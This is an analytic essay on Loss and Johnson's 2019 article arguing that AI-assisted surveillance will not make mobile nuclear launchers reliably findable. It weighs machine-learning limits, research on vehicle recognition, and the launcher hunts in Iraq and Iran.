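# Loss and Johnson's "Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?" (2019)

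## What Loss and Johnson argued, and the debate they entered

In September 2019 Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson published a short article, *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?*, in *War on the Rocks*, an American online magazine about national security. Some strategists had warned that artificial intelligence (AI) would help a powerful state find a rival's hidden nuclear weapons and destroy them all in a single attack, leaving the rival unable to retaliate. Loss and Johnson disagreed. They expected AI to bring modest improvements to the search for hidden weapons, but did not expect it, for the foreseeable future, to make the search reliable enough for a state to risk its survival on it.

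Loss worked at the Center for Global Security Research, a policy institute inside Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government. Johnson had worked at the same centre and was a doctoral candidate in computer science at Brigham Young University, applying game theory and network theory to wargames. Their mix of policy and technical backgrounds matters because much of their complaint was that strategists were arguing about AI without understanding how it works.

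### Why deterrence needs weapons that survive

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat works only if the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, an ability strategists call a second-strike capability. According to Legvold in *Contemplating Strategic Stability in a New Multipolar Nuclear World*, this capability had become the "gold standard" for a stable relationship by 1969, when the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating limits on their arsenals, though some policymakers on both sides never accepted that standard and kept looking for a way to escape mutual vulnerability.

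Counterforce, an attack on the enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities, is the way out, if there is one. In its limited form, damage limitation, which American doctrine openly includes, a state tries to destroy as many enemy weapons as possible so that a war does less harm. A disarming first strike, which Loss and Johnson call "splendid counter-force", is far more demanding because it must leave the enemy no nuclear weapon to retaliate with. In a longer paper on the same subject, *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (2019), Loss points out that a single working warhead could do unacceptable damage in reply, and that no country has ever attacked another's operational nuclear arsenal.

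States make such a strike harder by protecting their weapons or by hiding them. A missile in a concrete silo is hard to destroy but easy to find, and warheads have become accurate enough to threaten even hardened targets, which makes mobile weapons appealing. A mobile launcher, or transporter-erector-launcher (TEL), is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile. A missile submarine does a similar job from under the sea. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, observed that every nuclear-armed state had road-mobile missiles, missile submarines or both, even though mobile weapons generally carry less and are less accurate. Loss explains that North Korea, for example, put its missiles on vehicles that operate from underground shelters because it has an antiquated air force, submarines suited to coastal work and a small territory.

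If those vehicles became easy to find, that would do harm even before anyone fired. The economist Thomas Schelling, who developed much of deterrence theory, argued in 1960 that in a crisis the fear of a first strike can itself push a state to strike first. Acton builds on this idea, defining a crisis as stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first in the belief that the other is about to.

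First-strike stability is narrower and covers only the incentives that come from the forces themselves, such as how many weapons each side has and how vulnerable they are. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (1988), Kent, DeValk and Thaler of RAND, an American research institute, proposed a way to calculate it. They compared how badly a side would fare if it struck first with how badly it could fare if it waited and risked an enemy first strike.

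A simplified model shows the mechanism. Suppose a leader expects damage C₁ after striking first, because the enemy would retaliate with its surviving weapons, and damage C₂ after absorbing an enemy first strike. The leader puts the probability of an enemy attack at p and expects no damage from waiting if no attack comes. Striking first then looks better only if C₁ < p × C₂, or p > C₁/C₂. When both sides hide their forces well, the two damages are nearly equal, say 90 and 100, and the leader would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of an attack for striking first to make sense. If better sensors let the attacker destroy most of the enemy's launchers, C₁ might fall to 20, and the leader would need to be only just over 20 per cent sure.

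Real crises also involve panic, bad advice and misread signals, which is why Acton calls first-strike stability necessary but not sufficient for crisis stability. He thinks a frightened state is more likely to use a few nuclear weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than to launch an all-out strike.

Arms-race stability concerns the same fear over a period of years. It exists when fear of a first strike gives neither side a reason to enlarge or improve its arsenal. Acton gives the example of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who learned in early 1962 that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan during the 1961 Berlin crisis. The news seems to have contributed to his decision to send missiles to Cuba. Most writers use "strategic stability" to mean crisis stability and arms-race stability together.

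### From drone video to hidden missiles

The AI in this debate was developed because armed forces were collecting far more intelligence images than people could look at. On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven, a team to deal with this problem. In his founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work told the team to automate part of the analysis of drone video in the campaign against Islamic State (ISIS), using software that would detect and classify objects and alert an analyst. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, set out its aims in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. The software would begin with 38 classes of object. Cukor hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as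 much work, and said that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon".

Allen (2017) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that before Maven, a team of analysts working around the clock could get through only a fraction of the data from one drone. To train the software, people first had to label more than 150,000 images by hand, and the Maven team hoped to reach a million by the end of January 2018. Analysts were using the first algorithms on real missions by early December 2017, little more than six months after the project began. Allen thought this a remarkable success and expected a hundred imitations.

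According to Allen, outside experts had advised the department to begin with a problem that had plenty of data, where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would not be a disaster. This advice bears on the later argument because finding another country's nuclear missiles to destroy them meets none of these conditions.

The Pentagon was interested all the same. In June 2018 Reuters' *Deep in the Pentagon, a secret AI program* revealed several classified efforts to use AI to anticipate missile launches and track mobile launchers. The Trump administration wanted to more than triple the budget of one of them, to $83 million. Sources described a pilot project on North Korea and an early prototype, already being tested, that searched satellite images, radar and other data for patterns. According to budget documents, the work was expected to extend to China, Russia, Iran and terrorist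 groups. Some officials thought parts of the programme could become usable in the early 2020s. William Roberts, who directed AI work at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, told Reuters "We can't be wrong," contrasting the work with commercial AI, where being half right could be good enough.

Scholars had also been connecting AI to nuclear deterrence. Livermore held a workshop on AI and strategy in September 2018, and its reading list (Loss 2018, *Annotated Bibliography for Workshop*) gives a fair picture of the literature. Paul Bracken had argued in 2016 that computer vision and big-data analysis, combined with drones and precision weapons, were making mobile missiles quicker and cheaper to hunt. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press had argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate weapons were making it less effective to hide or harden nuclear forces. At RAND, Edward Geist and Andrew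 Lohn had warned in 2018 that even modest progress in AI could further strain nuclear stability by 2040.

Participants at the workshop disagreed. Some thought that AI-assisted surveillance might give an advanced power the ability to disarm a rival with conventional weapons alone, or at least the appearance of that ability, with missile defences to stop whatever the rival could still launch. Others thought this was exaggerated, citing unreliable data, networks that make baffling mistakes, and the difficulty of finding out why a system reached its answer. In *Assessing the Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence*, Gasser, Loss and Reddie (2018) recorded both views without choosing between them, but Loss took a side a year later.

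### The "dead hand" proposal

In their opening paragraphs, Loss and Johnson mention a separate argument about AI and nuclear weapons that was running in *War on the Rocks* that summer. On 16 August 2019, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, suggested that the United States might need an AI-based system to direct its nuclear response. They worried that a president might not have time to detect an attack, choose a response and transmit the order. A land-based missile from the Soviet Union took about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine-launched one about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six.

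Lowther and McGiffin considered three other remedies: forces better able to survive a first strike, a policy of pre-emption, and missiles placed close enough to put adversaries under the same time pressure. Under the fourth, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack, and AI would detect the attack, pick the matching response and direct it. The nickname comes from Perimeter, a Soviet system for launching the remaining arsenal if the leadership feared losing the ability to command it. Lowther and McGiffin's system would be more ambitious because it would assess the incoming threat and determine the response itself.

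O'Brien (2019) objected to the idea on 11 September in *Whither Skynet?*, arguing that the new Russian weapons had not changed the strategic balance. A glide vehicle is slower than a traditional missile over a long flight, so it gives leaders more warning, and American missile submarines at sea would survive an attack on Washington. He added that data in a crisis are likely to be false or missing, which is a problem for people and possibly a worse one for software. He accepted the use of AI to sort intelligence but did not want it to decide on a launch.

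Loss and Johnson cite the "dead hand" proposal as an example of writing that, for lack of technical understanding, obscures more than it illuminates. They do not go through it point by point, but move on to the use of AI to search for hidden forces. AI-assisted surveillance is supposed to make retaliation impossible, whereas a "dead hand" would try to guarantee it.

### The argument

Reduced to its steps, the article's case runs as follows.

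1. A disarming first strike needs near-perfect detection, because the prospect of even one surviving warhead would give any leader pause.
2. The data on launchers are poor. Photographs of commercial trucks are plentiful and photographs of missile launchers are scarce, and a picture shows what a vehicle looks like, which may not reveal what it is for.
3. Better algorithms cannot make up for poor data. Every design involves trade-offs, and some error always remains.
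4. Adversaries adapt. They can conceal launchers, change their appearance or corrupt the data that train the software, and nobody can test the system on a real strike beforehand.

From these Loss and Johnson conclude that AI "in itself will not diminish the deterrent value of today's nuclear forces".

The first premise is more important to the argument than its length suggests, as a simple calculation that Loss and Johnson leave out shows. Suppose a country has 20 launchers, the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each one, and every launcher found is destroyed. The attacker would destroy all 20 only 36 per cent of the time (0.95^20). At 99 per cent per launcher, the figure rises to 82 per cent, which still leaves nearly one chance in five of nuclear retaliation. The argument therefore requires only that AI fall a little short of perfect at recognising launchers, and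 the other three premises are reasons to think it will. Whether machine-learning theory supports the second and third premises is a technical question, while the failed hunt for Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, which Loss and Johnson cite, provides a historical test.

A critic of this conclusion can argue that detection will get close enough to perfect, or that a frightened leader would strike with much less than certainty. Loss and Johnson reject the first objection outright and partly grant the second. They accept that a marginal improvement in detection might tempt someone to strike or push a rival into riskier launch procedures, but they blame such dangers more on mistrust between states than on AI.

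Loss and Johnson also use "AI" narrowly, to mean chiefly automated image recognition, software that identifies and classifies objects in pictures. Loss defines the term that way in his longer paper. This keeps the argument manageable but limits its scope. They name missile submarines among the forces supposedly at risk, but nearly all their technical points concern vehicles in photographs and do not apply easily to finding submarines, which depends heavily on sound. A weakness in image recognition also does not settle what a military could do by combining pictures with intercepted communications and other signals. Loss accepts that launchers that fool the image software would still give off signals for other sensors to collect.

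That longer paper, dated 30 September 2019, reaches the same conclusion through an imagined crisis in Korea. Loss uses the crisis to show where AI would be used in the hunt for launchers. Sensors may capture a launcher, but a person or a program still has to recognise it in the data. He also says more about how North Korea might respond. For the technical case he relies heavily on a third paper, Johnson's "MAD in an AI Future?", also from Livermore in 2019 (MAD stands for mutual assured destruction). Loss cites Johnson's points that software trained on very few launchers can raise its accuracy score "by rarely or never identifying a mobile launcher", and that perfect results in simulated hunts cannot guarantee perfect results in a real one. The joint article makes both points in plainer words.

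## Does machine-learning theory rule out reliable recognition of launchers?

Since one surviving launcher can spoil a disarming strike, Loss and Johnson need only show that recognition software will keep making some mistakes. They make the stronger claim that AI has "inherent limitations", and cite machine-learning theory to argue that clever algorithms cannot make up for poor data. Most of the theory they cite supports only the weaker claim, and some of it has little to do with launchers. The best evidence for their view comes from experiments, many of them more recent than the article.

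### Rare launchers among common trucks

Machine-learning researchers use the term class imbalance for training data in which one kind of object, here trucks, vastly outnumbers another. As Johnson pointed out, software can score well on such data by hardly ever reporting a launcher.

Suppose, for example, that a set of satellite images contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are launchers (the numbers are invented). Software that labels no vehicle a launcher is right about the other 9,950, so it is 99.5 per cent accurate. A better program catches 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other vehicles. It finds about 48 launchers and raises about 100 false alarms, so its accuracy is only 99.0 per cent. A developer who compared only accuracy would choose the first program, even though it finds no launchers.

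The remedy is to aim at something other than accuracy. Most recognition software gives each vehicle a probability p of being a launcher, and the developer chooses how high p must be to raise an alarm. If a missed launcher costs M and a false alarm costs F, an alarm is worth raising whenever p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F/(F + M). Someone who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore set the threshold at 1 per cent, not 50. Reweighting has a similar effect during training, because it makes each launcher count as if it were many. Neither method tells the software anything new about what launchers look like, so fewer misses mean more false alarms. Continuing the invented example:

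| Threshold for an alarm | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 10 | about 10 |
| Medium | about 48 | about 2 | about 100 |
| Low | 49 | 1 | about 500 |

Class imbalance therefore does not force software to miss launchers, but catching the last few means accepting many more false alarms. How much of a problem that is depends on who deals with them. In a reply to the article three weeks later, *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, Kallenborn (2019) accepted the technical limits but pointed out that AI would not work alone. Analysts could check its candidates against other imagery, send more sensors to look, and narrow the search using what they know of the enemy's habits. He conceded that checking takes time. It also does not help find a launcher that the software never flagged, unless another source reveals it.

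### A successful search for fixed sites

Two years before the article appeared, a group at the University of Missouri tried this division of labour. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (2017), Marcum, Davis and colleagues trained a neural network to find air-defence sites in satellite images of south-eastern China. They had only 94 Chinese examples to train it on, all from outside the search area.

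To get around the shortage of training images, the Missouri group started with a network that had already learned general visual features from 1.2 million ordinary photographs. They also flipped, rotated and shifted their 94 images to make 893,376. Loss and Johnson expected such altered copies to produce more false positives, because some trucks would resemble the synthetic launchers. But in the group's tests on held-out images, the best network recognised 96.7 per cent of the sites and correctly rejected 99.7 per cent of the other images. The group had altered the negative examples in the same way as the positive ones.

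Developers can now also generate new images. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) describes a method that varies a vehicle's camouflage, equipment, distance and viewing angle while keeping its type the same. Synthetic data may therefore cause more false alarms, but it doesn't have to. Generated images still cannot supply the details of a launcher that only the enemy's army has seen.

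In the actual search, the Missouri network scanned 19.7 million overlapping image squares covering about 88,640 square kilometres. Marcum and colleagues raised the alarm threshold to 99 per cent because they thought 50 per cent would produce too many false alarms to be practical. That left about 9,300 detections, which a second program grouped into about 2,100 candidate locations. There were 16 real sites. Four people with no experience of image analysis then reviewed the candidates in an average of 42 minutes, or little more than a second per candidate. More experienced analysts searching without the software had needed about 60 hours. Both groups scored about 90 per cent on F1, a measure that combines the share of real sites found with the share of reported sites that were real.

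Nobody who used the software found more than 15 of the 16 sites. The network had detected the missing site with 99.999 per cent confidence, but the grouping program discarded it as an isolated detection. One of the novices also rejected four real sites that the software had displayed. So a search can fail even when the recognition works. Such failures can be reduced. In a follow-up study, *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) cut detection errors in the same area by more than 85 per cent by looking for the parts of a site separately and combining the results.

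These sites stay in place, unlike mobile missile launchers, and that difference is important when searching for the launchers. The network learned to recognise a pattern of launch pads up to about 250 metres across, whether or not any missiles were there. An analyst who is unsure about a possible site can look again next week, but a mobile launcher could have moved by then.

### What a picture leaves out

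Loss and Johnson next argue that a vehicle's form may not reveal its function. If a launcher has a distinctive shape, a program can learn to label that shape "launcher" without understanding what the vehicle does. But some vehicles with different jobs look the same, such as identical launchers carrying nuclear and conventional missiles, and neither a program nor a person can tell them apart by appearance alone. The Missouri group had a similar problem when labelling its data. A single image often could not show whether a site was active, inactive or abandoned, because crews move launchers between sites and park them in nearby buildings. Other signals may supply the information that a single image lacks.

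The "curse of dimensionality" is a more general worry about images. Suppose a program sorts each feature of a vehicle into ten ranges. Two features give 100 possible combinations and six give a million, so a fixed number of examples covers a smaller share of them as features are added. Loss and Johnson conclude that sharper or three-dimensional images would require exponentially more memory and running time.

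That would follow if a program had to learn every combination separately, but real images have regularities that make this unnecessary. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and a truck moved ten pixels to the left is still a truck. Designers build these regularities into image networks, and the computing that a typical network of the Missouri kind needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. The Missouri network took in more than 150,000 numbers per image, yet it learned from 94 sites and processed the whole search area in about 13 hours on four graphics processors.

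### Bias, variance and free lunches

The bias-variance trade-off concerns how closely a program should follow its training data. For a program that predicts a number, the expected squared error on new cases has three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + irreducible error

Bias is the error a program makes when it is too simple to capture the real pattern. Variance is the error it makes when it follows its training examples so closely that different examples would have led it to a different answer. Loss and Johnson say that reducing one generally increases the other and that some error always remains.

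The trade-off is less regular than it once seemed. In many experiments, error on new data rises as a model becomes just large enough to fit its training examples perfectly, then falls again as the model grows further, a pattern called double descent. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give a reason why very large models can generalise. With probability at least 1 − δ, a model's error on new data is no greater than

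training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here n is the number of training examples and K is, roughly, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the trained model. The number of adjustable parameters does not appear, so a huge model can still do well if what it has learned is simple.

The formula does not guarantee near-perfect recognition by a model trained on a few dozen launchers. Even if K were only 1,000 bits, keeping the second term below five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence would take about 140,000 examples. A model may do far better than its guarantee, as the Missouri network did, but nobody could know that from the formula.

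Irreducible error is irreducible only for a given set of measurements. If launchers and fuel trucks look identical from above, no analysis of overhead photographs will tell them apart, but a radar or heat sensor might. Loss and Johnson are right that theory provides no way to reach zero error, but the equation doesn't determine whether the remaining error is one vehicle in ten or one in a million.

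They also argue that no algorithm can outperform all others on every problem, a result known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Loss cites David Wolpert's 1996 version. Applied to a set of vehicles, the theorem covers every possible way of labelling them as launchers or trucks, including ways that follow no pattern. For each labelling in which an unseen vehicle is a launcher, another agrees on all the training examples but makes that vehicle a truck. Averaged over all labellings, every method is therefore right about unseen vehicles half the time.

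Goldblum and colleagues reply that almost all of these imaginary labellings are random noise, whereas real data have structure. In one experiment, they rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks were still biased toward the correct labels over random ones. Finding launchers is one structured problem, so we can learn very little about it from an average over all conceivable problems. An attacker also needs only a good enough algorithm, not the best possible one. Goldblum and colleagues do distinguish the theorem from cases in which a model fails on unfamiliar or deliberately deceptive data. Those cases support Loss and Johnson's argument better than the theorem does.

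### The travelling salesman

Loss and Johnson use the travelling-salesman problem to show that AI cannot simply be scaled up. The problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. They note that ten cities can be put in 3,628,800 orders, and 60 cities in more orders than there are atoms in the known universe. With 120 cities, even a supercomputer with a processor for every atom would need longer than the age of the universe.

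These figures are for a computer that checks every route, but mathematicians had solved larger cases without doing so long before 2019. Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009), in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*, published a proof that one route was the shortest possible. The method starts with an easier version of the problem, in which the salesman may take fractions of a road. The answer to this version cannot be longer than the shortest real route, so it gives a lower bound on that route's length. The solver then adds conditions that every real route must satisfy, which raises the bound, and splits the remaining possibilities into smaller groups.

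The best known route in this case had a length of 142,382,641. The proof shows that every group of alternatives has a lower bound above 142,382,640. All the distances are whole numbers, so no shorter route can exist. Finding the solution took more than 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* describes a similar solution that researchers computed for a real road map between December 2024 and March 2025.

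The problem remains hard in general because no known method is guaranteed to be fast for every list of cities. Searching images for launchers is different because software can examine each image separately, so twice as many images take about twice as much work.

Loss and Johnson also wrote that AI lacks the capacity for "conjecture and criticism". That is no longer true. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that an AI system had proved a long-open conjecture in quantum computing. That result does not show that software can find launchers, since skill at mathematics does not reveal what is under a camouflage net.

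### New places, new angles and disguise

Loss and Johnson have a stronger case when they warn that AI may fail badly in an unfamiliar environment. Radar images provide a good test of this warning. Synthetic aperture radar, one of the main sensors proposed for finding launchers, builds a picture from radio echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. For decades researchers tested their software on MSTAR, a 1990s American collection of radar images of ten military vehicles, and the best scores reached about 99 per cent.

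Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) argued in *ATRNet-STAR* that such scores reflected idealised conditions, since the MSTAR vehicles were centred in images of grassland. They spent nearly two years assembling a larger collection, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, and found that methods that had done well on older data did poorly when the scene or viewing angle changed.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicles in both collections and trained a modern network on the backgrounds alone. The network still named the right vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time on MSTAR, where guessing would score 10 per cent, and 63.3 per cent of the time on the newer collection, where guessing would score 2.5 per cent. It had learned which patch of ground went with which vehicle. This supports Loss and Johnson's remark that AI has trouble discarding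 unimportant features.

That shortcut fails when the vehicle moves to different surroundings. When Shaya trained the network on images from sandstone and bare-soil scenes, it was 96.8 per cent accurate on other images from those scenes but only 22.8 per cent accurate on factory, urban and woodland scenes. Hiding the background raised the latter figure only to 30.8 per cent, so the background explains some, but far from all, of the failure. A network first trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, with 16.8 per cent accuracy on the new scenes.

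Accuracy also depended on the angle from which the radar looked down. With the amount of training data held constant, average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Shaya then added training images of most vehicle types at the test angle but left out a few types. When the nearest training images of the missing types were 45 degrees away, accuracy on those types was 9.0 per cent, compared with 22.4 per cent when no type had training images at the test angle. The network mostly mistook the missing types for types it had been trained on at that angle. In a real hunt, a network could likewise mistake a launcher for a truck if its training images showed the truck from the radar's current angle but the launcher only from other angles.

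None of these figures is an estimate of how many launchers a military system would miss. Telling 40 civilian vehicles apart is harder in some ways than separating a large missile launcher from everything else, though Shaya made the task easier by giving the network images that each contained one vehicle. An intelligence agency would also have more data and could combine several sensors. But the experiments do show that a score of 99 per cent on familiar images is a poor guide to performance somewhere new.

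An adversary can make conditions unfamiliar on purpose. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a test for this. It covers 15 classes of military vehicle, with 24 training images per class and 303 test images of vehicles under branches, netting or camouflage designed to work against several kinds of sensor. The pictures are mostly close-ups from the ground, so the vehicles remain easy to see. Identifying them is harder, because camouflage covers the details that distinguish similar types. Finding them may also be difficult in satellite images.

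Loss and Johnson add that an enemy might poison the training data by planting false or mislabelled examples to mislead the software. The enemy would have to get these examples into the training data and past the people who check it. Kallenborn recommends that the United States consider poisoning data to protect its own forces. Neither poisoning nor disguise is certain to work. Developers can train the software on disguised vehicles once they have seen them, but an attacker cannot assume that the enemy will keep using the same disguises.

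### Testing without a war

The last technical objection is that nobody can test the complete system in a real disarming strike because, as Loss explains, a trial against another country's nuclear forces would risk nuclear escalation. But a military can still test the recognition software on photographs of its own launchers, or on old images in which analysts already know where the enemy's launchers were. Researchers also stage field trials. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), for example, uses images from trials in France and Norway that simulated operational conditions, including bad weather, camouflage and small, distant objects. By comparison, its public dataset, which has about 50 images of each of 18 military vehicle types, consists mostly of clear pictures with the vehicle in the middle.

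The number of test cases is a serious constraint. To be 95 per cent confident that software misses fewer than 1 per cent of launchers, a tester would need it to recognise the launcher in every one of about 300 independent images, since 0.99^299 is just under 5 per cent. Hundreds of pictures of the same few vehicles on the same base would not be independent. Kallenborn notes that the public cannot easily judge whether a state has enough data, because the data and the means of collecting them are likely to be highly classified.

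Even 300 successes would give that assurance only for conditions like those in the test. In a crisis, crews might move to places they had never used in peacetime and hide their launchers in new ways. The same problem would also affect human analysts and any other method of finding launchers. Software might still work very well, but an attacker would have no sound way of knowing beforehand that it would find every launcher.

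## Evidence on finding and destroying launchers and submarines

Recognising a launcher is only one step towards destroying it. The attacker must also have a sensor in the right place, keep track of the vehicle, and hit it before it moves away or fires. In a disarming strike, the attacker must do this for every launcher at nearly the same time.

Suppose a country has 50 launchers, and the attacker's chance of finding each one is independent of the others (the numbers are invented).

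| Chance of finding each launcher | Average number missed | Chance of finding all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 | about 8% |
| 95% on each of two independent looks | about 0.1 | about 88% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | about 95% |

A second look helps so much because a launcher escapes only if both looks miss it. If each look has a 5 per cent chance of missing it, the chance that both do is 0.25 per cent. But this holds only if the looks fail for different reasons, so that the same disguise or hiding place doesn't defeat both. Radar works through cloud that would block a camera, but a mountain tunnel hides a launcher from both. If each launcher has even a 1 per cent chance of being somewhere no sensor can reach, the chance of finding all 50 is at most about 61 per cent, however often the attacker looks.

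### The Scud hunt of 1991

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition flew about 1,500 air strikes in 43 days against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, and special forces claimed roughly 20 more. The paper quotes the official review of the air war, in which Thomas Keaney and Eliot Cohen could not confirm that coalition aircraft had destroyed any. Most, and possibly all, of the objects the aircrews hit were decoys, tanker trucks that looked just like launchers on infrared and radar, or other vehicles. The Iraqis also drove their launchers away soon after firing.

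The United States prepared much more thoroughly for its 2003 invasion of Iraq. Fifteen intelligence agencies and commands mapped the likely launch areas, the roads launchers might use and the places they might hide. No Scuds appeared, so the preparations went untested. Loss thinks American forces would probably have done better than in 1991.

In a footnote, Loss also acknowledges an objection from the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green. They consider 1991 a poor analogy for a hunt for modern nuclear missiles, partly because the technology is so old. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington policy institute, summarises their case and explains that the stakes and the intelligence were different too. A state that meant to attack nuclear forces could study them for years beforehand.

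### Iran in 2025 and 2026

CSIS regards Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025 as a closer comparison. Israel had spent years infiltrating the Iranian military and smuggled attack drones into the country. According to ProPublica, about 70 commandos working for Israel opened fire on air-defence batteries and missile launchers at 3 a.m. on the first day.

Israeli officers told The Jerusalem Post that Iran had started with about 400 launchers, but their estimates of the share destroyed ranged from half to about two-thirds. The Times of Israel reported the military's figures as about 250 destroyed and 100 left, which implies a starting total nearer 350. By any of these figures, Israel did far better than the coalition did in 1991. But Iran still fired 150 ballistic missiles in its first two waves of retaliation, even though Israel had prepared for years and attacked by surprise. Later waves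 had only tens of missiles.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Israel estimated that Iran had about 470 launchers at the start of this war, This Is Beirut reported. Within ten days Israel claimed to have destroyed more than 300, according to The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran’s ballistic missile crews* (2026), while outside analysts thought 100 to 200 might remain. Progress then seems to have stalled. The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the count had barely changed after another week of heavy bombing.

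Later estimates differed widely. In early April, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN, in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, that American intelligence thought about half of Iran's launchers were intact. Israeli officials thought only 20 to 25 per cent were operational. Much of the gap comes from launchers that strikes had trapped underground without destroying them. The American total may include these launchers, while the Israeli total excludes them.

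By May the American estimate had risen to about 70 per cent of the mobile launchers, according to a New York Times report summarised in The New Arab's *Despite Trump's claims, US intelligence says Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal*. Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) reported that Iran had by then regained access to most of its missile sites, launchers and underground facilities, so its crews had probably dug out many launchers that strikes had only buried. In November, American officials still estimated that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*, said such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information".

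Iran's rate of fire fell much more clearly. By This Is Beirut's count, Iran launched about 80 missiles on the first day of the 2026 war, 60 on the second and 30 on the third, then 10 to 20 a day over the following weeks. Destroyed launchers probably account for part of the fall, but the rate also drops when crews stay in their tunnels to avoid drones.

The Irish Times describes how the hunt for Iran's launchers worked. Crews loaded missiles and entered targeting data inside mountain tunnels, then drove out to fire. This could take as little as ten minutes from a prepared site, but a roadside or field could add half an hour. Drones watched the tunnel mouths and caught some launchers as they came out. Satellites detected others by the heat when they fired. Iran also hid launchers in barns, in thickets and under bridges, but resupply trucks could lead the hunters to them.

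The clearest documented use of AI in finding launchers is to locate them after they have fired. An Israeli air force system called Tashan identifies launchers in Iran, Lebanon and Yemen immediately after a launch, according to Ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield*. That can stop a crew from firing again, but it would be too late in a disarming nuclear strike because the first missile would already be in the air.

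American forces used the Maven Smart System, the successor to the 2017 drone-video project. The system now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that it helped choose targets in a campaign that struck more than 13,000 of them in 38 days. Its vision software marks possible targets in live video, and people check the labels (CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*). Klare gives no figure for launchers, so AI's contribution is hard to separate from that of drones, informants and control of the air.

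A nuclear attacker would have a harder task than Israel and the United States had in Iran. They had weeks, and they could keep drones over the launch areas because Iran's air defences had failed. Iranian crews also had to expose themselves repeatedly to keep firing, whereas a nuclear state might need to launch only one missile. But a nuclear attacker could destroy launchers without knowing exactly where they were, and trapping a launcher underground for a few weeks might be enough if the war ended before it could get out. The Iranian campaigns are therefore good evidence that a well-prepared attacker can greatly reduce a missile force, but little evidence that it could prevent all retaliation.

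### Watching the roads and hitting the target

Loss and Johnson describe a search for North Korea's launchers that Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modelled in 2017. In the model, twenty radar satellites could cover at least 90 per cent of the country's roads on as many as 50 passes a day. Eight drones, four outside North Korean airspace and four inside, could keep about 97 per cent of the roads under constant watch.

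Loss objects that Lieber and Press assumed an attacker would identify every launcher its sensors captured. A radar can follow a large truck along a road without revealing whether it carries a missile, and more sensors give analysts more trucks to examine. If sensors cover 97 per cent of the roads, the chance of seeing a given launcher may also be higher or lower than 97 per cent. A launcher may drive out of an unwatched stretch, but a crew that knows where the gaps are can wait in one.

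Suppose the attacker does know where a launcher is. The launcher can still move while the weapon is on its way, a problem that RAND built into a model described by Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* If a launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction, then after ten minutes it could be anywhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometres. After five minutes the circle is only a quarter of that size. (The speed is an illustration, not RAND's figure.)

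In the model, covering one launcher at a flight time of ten minutes takes three 475-kiloton W88 warheads or five 100-kiloton W76 warheads. Fifty launchers would therefore take 150 W88s, even if the attacker knew each launcher's location when it began the attack. One or two nuclear cruise missiles per launcher would be enough if fired from close by, and at flight times of a few minutes even conventional weapons might work. AI could also help by tracking the launcher and updating a weapon in flight, because the area to cover depends on how far the launcher can move after the last update. But Geist and Lohn expected opportunities for such an attack to last only minutes, and the attacker would first have to move its weapons close to the launchers.

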